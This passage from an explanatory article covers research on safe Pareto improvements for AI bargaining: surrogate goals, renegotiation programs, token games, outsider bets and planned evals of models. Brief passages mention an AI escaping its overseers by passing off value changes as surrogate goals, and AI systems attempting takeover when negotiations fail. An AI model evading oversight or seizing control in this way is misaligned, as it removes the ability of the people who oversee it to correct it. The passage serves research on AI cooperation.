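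In the pump game, for example, B could have its agent treat a yellow barn as just as bad as a flooded cellar, although B itself doesn't care what colour its barn is. Suppose painting the barn yellow would lower A's payoff by 0.9. A can now threaten either to switch off the pump or to keep it running and paint the barn.

| What A does if B stops paying | A gets | B's agent values this at | B really gets |
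|---|---|---|---|
| Switches off the pump | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays for the pump alone and paints the barn | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |

If both threats are equally credible, B's agent is as likely to give in to one as to the other. A prefers to threaten the barn because it loses slightly less by carrying out that threat. If B's agent gives in, A gets 3 and B gets 2, as before. If B's agent refuses and A carries out the threat, B's barn ends up yellow but its cellar stays dry.

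B's agent must take the new threat at least as seriously as the old one. Otherwise, A would go back to threatening the pump. DiGiovanni calls a policy "concession-equivalent" if it gives in equally often to both kinds of threat, and notes that an agent can follow such a policy without changing its other preferences. The farmer who owns B must not interfere either. Once A has threatened the barn, the farmer would rather overrule his agent and get 3 than keep paying and get 2. If A expects him to, the surrogate goal no longer protects the pump.

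A also has to believe that B's agent has the surrogate goal. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda notes that others are unlikely to be able to identify an advanced AI system's goals easily, so the system may have to reveal them through its actions. It suggests that an agent might use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, to show its surrogate goal while hiding how it would respond to a threat. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive different threats are. If painting the barn would really cost A 1.2, A will still threaten the pump. If it would cost A almost nothing, A may make threats it would not have made before.

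An agent that has adopted one surrogate goal might adopt another to protect the first. Each new target must be slightly cheaper for A to threaten than the last. If each is 10% cheaper, carrying out a threat against the tenth would cost A only about a third as much as flooding its own cellar. A would then have reason to make many more threats, and B's agent would give in to some of them.

Surrogate goals would be of little use if every agent reasoned like Gauthier's, which can't sincerely make most threats. They protect B from agents that can sincerely make those threats.

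### Renegotiation programs

Agents can also leave their goals alone and agree on what to do if bargaining fails. DiGiovanni and colleagues design programs that do this. In the simplest version, A's program does the following:

1. It checks whether B's program also renegotiates. If not, it bargains as it would have by default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs bargained by default.
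3. If that outcome is wasteful, it proposes an alternative that is at least as good for both.
4. If B's program proposes the same alternative, both carry it out. Otherwise, they stay with the default outcome.

The alternative may still be unpleasant. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share, and B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when these conflict, each attempts a takeover without doomsday devices. Two countries on the brink of war could similarly agree to a lottery for the disputed territory, with each country's odds matching its chance of winning the war. Neither side has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of a fair division.

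### Softer conflict and higher demands

Renegotiation may change what the parties demand, even though it seems to help everyone. Suppose A and B are playing the demand game's mixed equilibrium, and they agree to settle for 30 each instead of 10 if both demand 60.

| | Conflict brings 10 each | Conflict brings 30 each, same demands | Conflict brings 30 each, new equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each demands 60 | 40% | 40% | 67% |
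| Chance of conflict | 16% | 16% | 44% |
| What each expects | 40 | 43.2 | 40 |

If the agents don't change how often they demand 60, each gains 20 in the 16% of cases that end in conflict, or 3.2 on average. But demanding 60 is now less risky. If B demands 60 with probability *p*, A expects 60 − 30*p* from demanding 60, compared with 60 − 50*p* before. The new payoff equals the 40 A gets from the lower demand when *p* is two thirds, and the same is true for B. In the new equilibrium, conflict therefore occurs in about 44% of cases, and each agent expects 40, the same as before the damage was limited.

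B does worse if only A raises its demands. If A always demands 60 and B continues as before, A expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48, and B expects 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 30 = 36. B would have expected 40 without the agreement, so before joining, B should want proof that the agreement won't lead A to demand more.

DiGiovanni discusses two standards for this proof. Participation independence requires A to make the same demands whether or not B joins. Foreknowledge independence requires A to make the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that B would not join.

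An agent can meet the first standard and fail the second. Suppose A expects most of its neighbours to accept the softer conflict, so it adopts a policy of demanding 60 two thirds of the time, even from those that refuse. B still demands 60 with probability 0.4. Once A has adopted this policy, B expects 40 if it joins and about 34.7 if it stays out. But B would also have expected 40 if A had never heard of renegotiation. Neighbours that refuse to join are worse off than before and clash with A 27% of the time instead of 16%.

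DiGiovanni finds the argument for participation independence simple, because it ensures that joining doesn't worsen B's bargaining position. It is less clear why B should insist on foreknowledge independence, though some researchers consider it important. The example gives one reason, which is that if A fails this standard, the method can cause conflicts with uninvolved agents.

### When each agent prefers to take part

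DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each agent expects to do at least as well with a program that renegotiates as with its default program. They don't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium or predict each other correctly. The main condition is that each agent is certain the others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, meaning that if renegotiation fails, they will treat its program exactly as they would have treated its default program.

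The proof then has two cases. If B's program doesn't agree on an alternative, A gets what it would have got anyway. If it does, A gets at least that much. The researchers also assume that an agent chooses to renegotiate when it expects to do equally well either way.

However, A and B still have to propose the same alternative. A might propose 55 for itself and 45 for B, while B proposes 55 for itself and 45 for A. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, and it could bring back the dispute the agents were trying to avoid. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one agent without hurting the other.

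The set of outcomes a program accepts can depend on the other program. If A accepted 40 each from every program, it might lose by being accommodating, because the rule might pick that outcome even when B would also have accepted 50 for A and 30 for itself. A can instead accept 40 each only from a B that would not agree to anything better for A.

Under slightly stronger conditions, the researchers prove that each agent gets at least the lowest payoff it would receive in any efficient outcome, meaning any outcome that can't be improved for one agent without hurting the other. In the demand game, the efficient outcomes give one agent 60 and the other 40, so each is guaranteed at least 40, even if both demand 60 and neither backs down. In the meeting example, the assistants would settle on slot 3.

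The fallback of 40 is exactly what each agent would have got by giving in completely, so neither can gain by clashing instead. A higher fallback would encourage aggression. If B could fall back to 45, demanding 60 would get it 60 if A gave in and 45 if they clashed. Giving in would get it only 40, so B would always demand 60.

But B can't get less from a clash either, so it has little to lose by demanding 60. If both agents always did so, they would clash every time and get 40 each. DiGiovanni acknowledges a similar problem in the programs from the 2024 paper, which offer the fallback even to an opponent that renegotiates more aggressively because of it. He expects that making the offer conditional would solve this but hasn't yet confirmed it formally. The guarantee still helps agents that would otherwise get 10, and the researchers show that their method can't always guarantee more.

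DiGiovanni lists other assumptions that need work. The proofs assume that agents commit independently of one another, but a real agent might announce its commitment early to influence the others. He reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but wants to check it more precisely. Agents must also be able to verify how another agent would have behaved in situations that never arose. Otherwise, B can't know whether A would have demanded less if B had refused to join.

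The assumption about punishment could also fail. B might check only whether A uses these methods at all and demand more from every agent that does, perhaps because it worries that reacting to the details of A's program would make it exploitable. A's willingness to renegotiate would then leave it worse off, even against opponents that never renegotiate.

### Why compare with the default?

Oesterheld has raised a different objection to his own theory. An agent should prefer a safe improvement on its default strategy to the default itself. But the agent may have other options, and the theory doesn't show that the improvement is better than those.

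In the demand game, A and B each expect 43.2 if they leave their demands unchanged and soften conflict to 30. But if A thinks B will still demand 60 only 40% of the time, A can expect 48 by instructing its agent always to demand 60. A therefore has a reason to do so, even after being shown that 43.2 is more than 40.

DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by finding a change that improves on every strategy an agent might use, not just on one default. Their programs can take any program as the default, including one that always demands 60, and add renegotiation to it. A can then decide separately what to demand and whether to renegotiate. This answers Oesterheld's question, but it lets A bring a very aggressive demand into the agreement, so B still needs assurance that A didn't make that demand because of the agreement.

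Oesterheld has suggested that an agent first adopt a surrogate goal and only then decide on its other commitments. An agent that really objects to a yellow barn has a reason not to provoke threats involving one. If its owner sets the demands first and adds the surrogate goal later, the owner can make provocative demands, knowing that others will threaten something he doesn't care about.

### Token games and outside bets

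Surrogate goals and special instructions work only if others can tell what an agent is trying to achieve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe improvements that others can check afterwards from the players' actions. In their main method, the players first play a "token game". Each writes down a choice, they reveal their choices at the same time, and an agreed rule translates the result into real actions. A court could then check whether each player did what the rule required, without knowing why it made its choice.

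The token game must give the players the same incentives as the original game, so that they make the same choices. Any change to a player's payoffs must therefore add the same amount to all of them, multiply them all by the same positive number, or do both. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works through an example based on the game of chicken.

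| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| The first dares, the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| The first swerves, the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the players have no new reason to dare. The extra value comes from a third option, in which the second player concedes and the first gets 8. The second player gets nothing from this option, so it would never choose it alone. Here the second player commits to concede unless both choose to dare, and the first commits to give the second 3, 4 or 5 of the 8, depending on what they chose.

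This doesn't work in the demand game. A 60–40 split already uses all 100 units, so neither agent's payoff can rise without lowering the other's. Any stretch or shift of A's payoffs that keeps 60 and 40 fixed also keeps the conflict payoff at 10. Softening conflict to 30 therefore changes the game's incentives, which is why the agents raised their demands. They could be expected to keep their old demands only if they treated the softer conflict as if it still gave them 10, as the representatives of Aliceland and Bobbesia did with the harmless clash.

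Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper offers another solution, which is to involve an outsider. A and B write down their demands as before. They then share out all 100 units, whatever they wrote, but keep only what they would have got in the original game. They owe the rest to an outsider who has paid for this right in advance. In the demand game's mixed equilibrium, the outsider expects 0.16 × 80 + 0.36 × 20 = 20. If he pays that much and A and B divide it equally, the results are:

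| Demands | Original payoffs | Paid to the outsider | Payoffs including the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 10, 10 | 80 | 20, 20 |
| 60 and 40 | 60, 40 | 0 | 70, 50 |
| 40 and 40 | 40, 40 | 20 | 50, 50 |

Every payoff rises by 10, so neither agent has a reason to change its demand. Each expects 50 instead of 40, and nothing is wasted. The outsider breaks even on average, but unlike A and B, he is making an ordinary bet and has to estimate how often they will clash.

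The scheme needs several restrictions to prevent abuse. A and B must not commit to a demand before the sale, or they could raise the price by making conflict more likely. The price must stay secret until they have chosen, because it would reveal what the outsider expects them to do. The outsider must also have no way of influencing A and B, since it collects most when they clash. That may be hard to guarantee if the outsider is another AI agent in the same market.

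Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested how often safe improvements exist in randomly generated two-player games, using 50,000 games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments between the players produced substantially more and larger improvements than earlier methods. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because payments can move gains from one player to the other. Results from random payoffs are weak evidence of how often the methods would work in actual disputes, which tend to have particular structures.

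A third party could use the same reasoning to design a setting where other agents will bargain. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play. The operator of a market for AI agents could likewise prefer one set of rules to another without predicting which agents would get the better deals.

### Early choices that rule these methods out

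DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but people or early AI systems might rule them out by mistake. The simplest such mistake is to make a crude commitment too soon. An agent irrevocably bound to demand 60 and accept no alternative can't renegotiate, even if it later meets an opponent that would have agreed to a harmless fallback.

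A company's rule against an AI changing its values without human approval could also prevent the AI from adopting surrogate goals, for example if a war had killed everyone who could approve them. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach a human. The exception would need careful wording, because an AI that wanted to escape its overseers could describe other changes to its values as surrogate goals.

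Other early choices could leave the methods available but give agents less reason to use them. If surrogate goals work only when an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments, nobody may accept a surrogate goal that a developer adds after training an agent to bargain hard. The rules for moving first are also unclear. If it is harder to persuade others to take part once one side has committed, waiting too long could also give agents less reason to use the methods.

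CLR plans to test whether current models make such mistakes. The tests would look for models that recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, misjudge whether a proposal is a safe Pareto improvement, or reject one because they misunderstand the other party's incentives. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for these tests and what would count as a clear failure.

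The agenda reports that, in the researchers' experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background, though they help with some tasks. It gives no test scores. These impressions are a weak basis for predicting how a model would bargain, because how well a model explains the theory may not predict whether it would accept a sensible fallback or lock in 60.

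DiGiovanni is cautious about using the tests to change how models behave. A model trained to avoid hasty commitments might also put off the commitments that safe Pareto improvements require. CLR therefore plans to focus on clear mistakes in reasoning rather than discourage firm bargaining in general.
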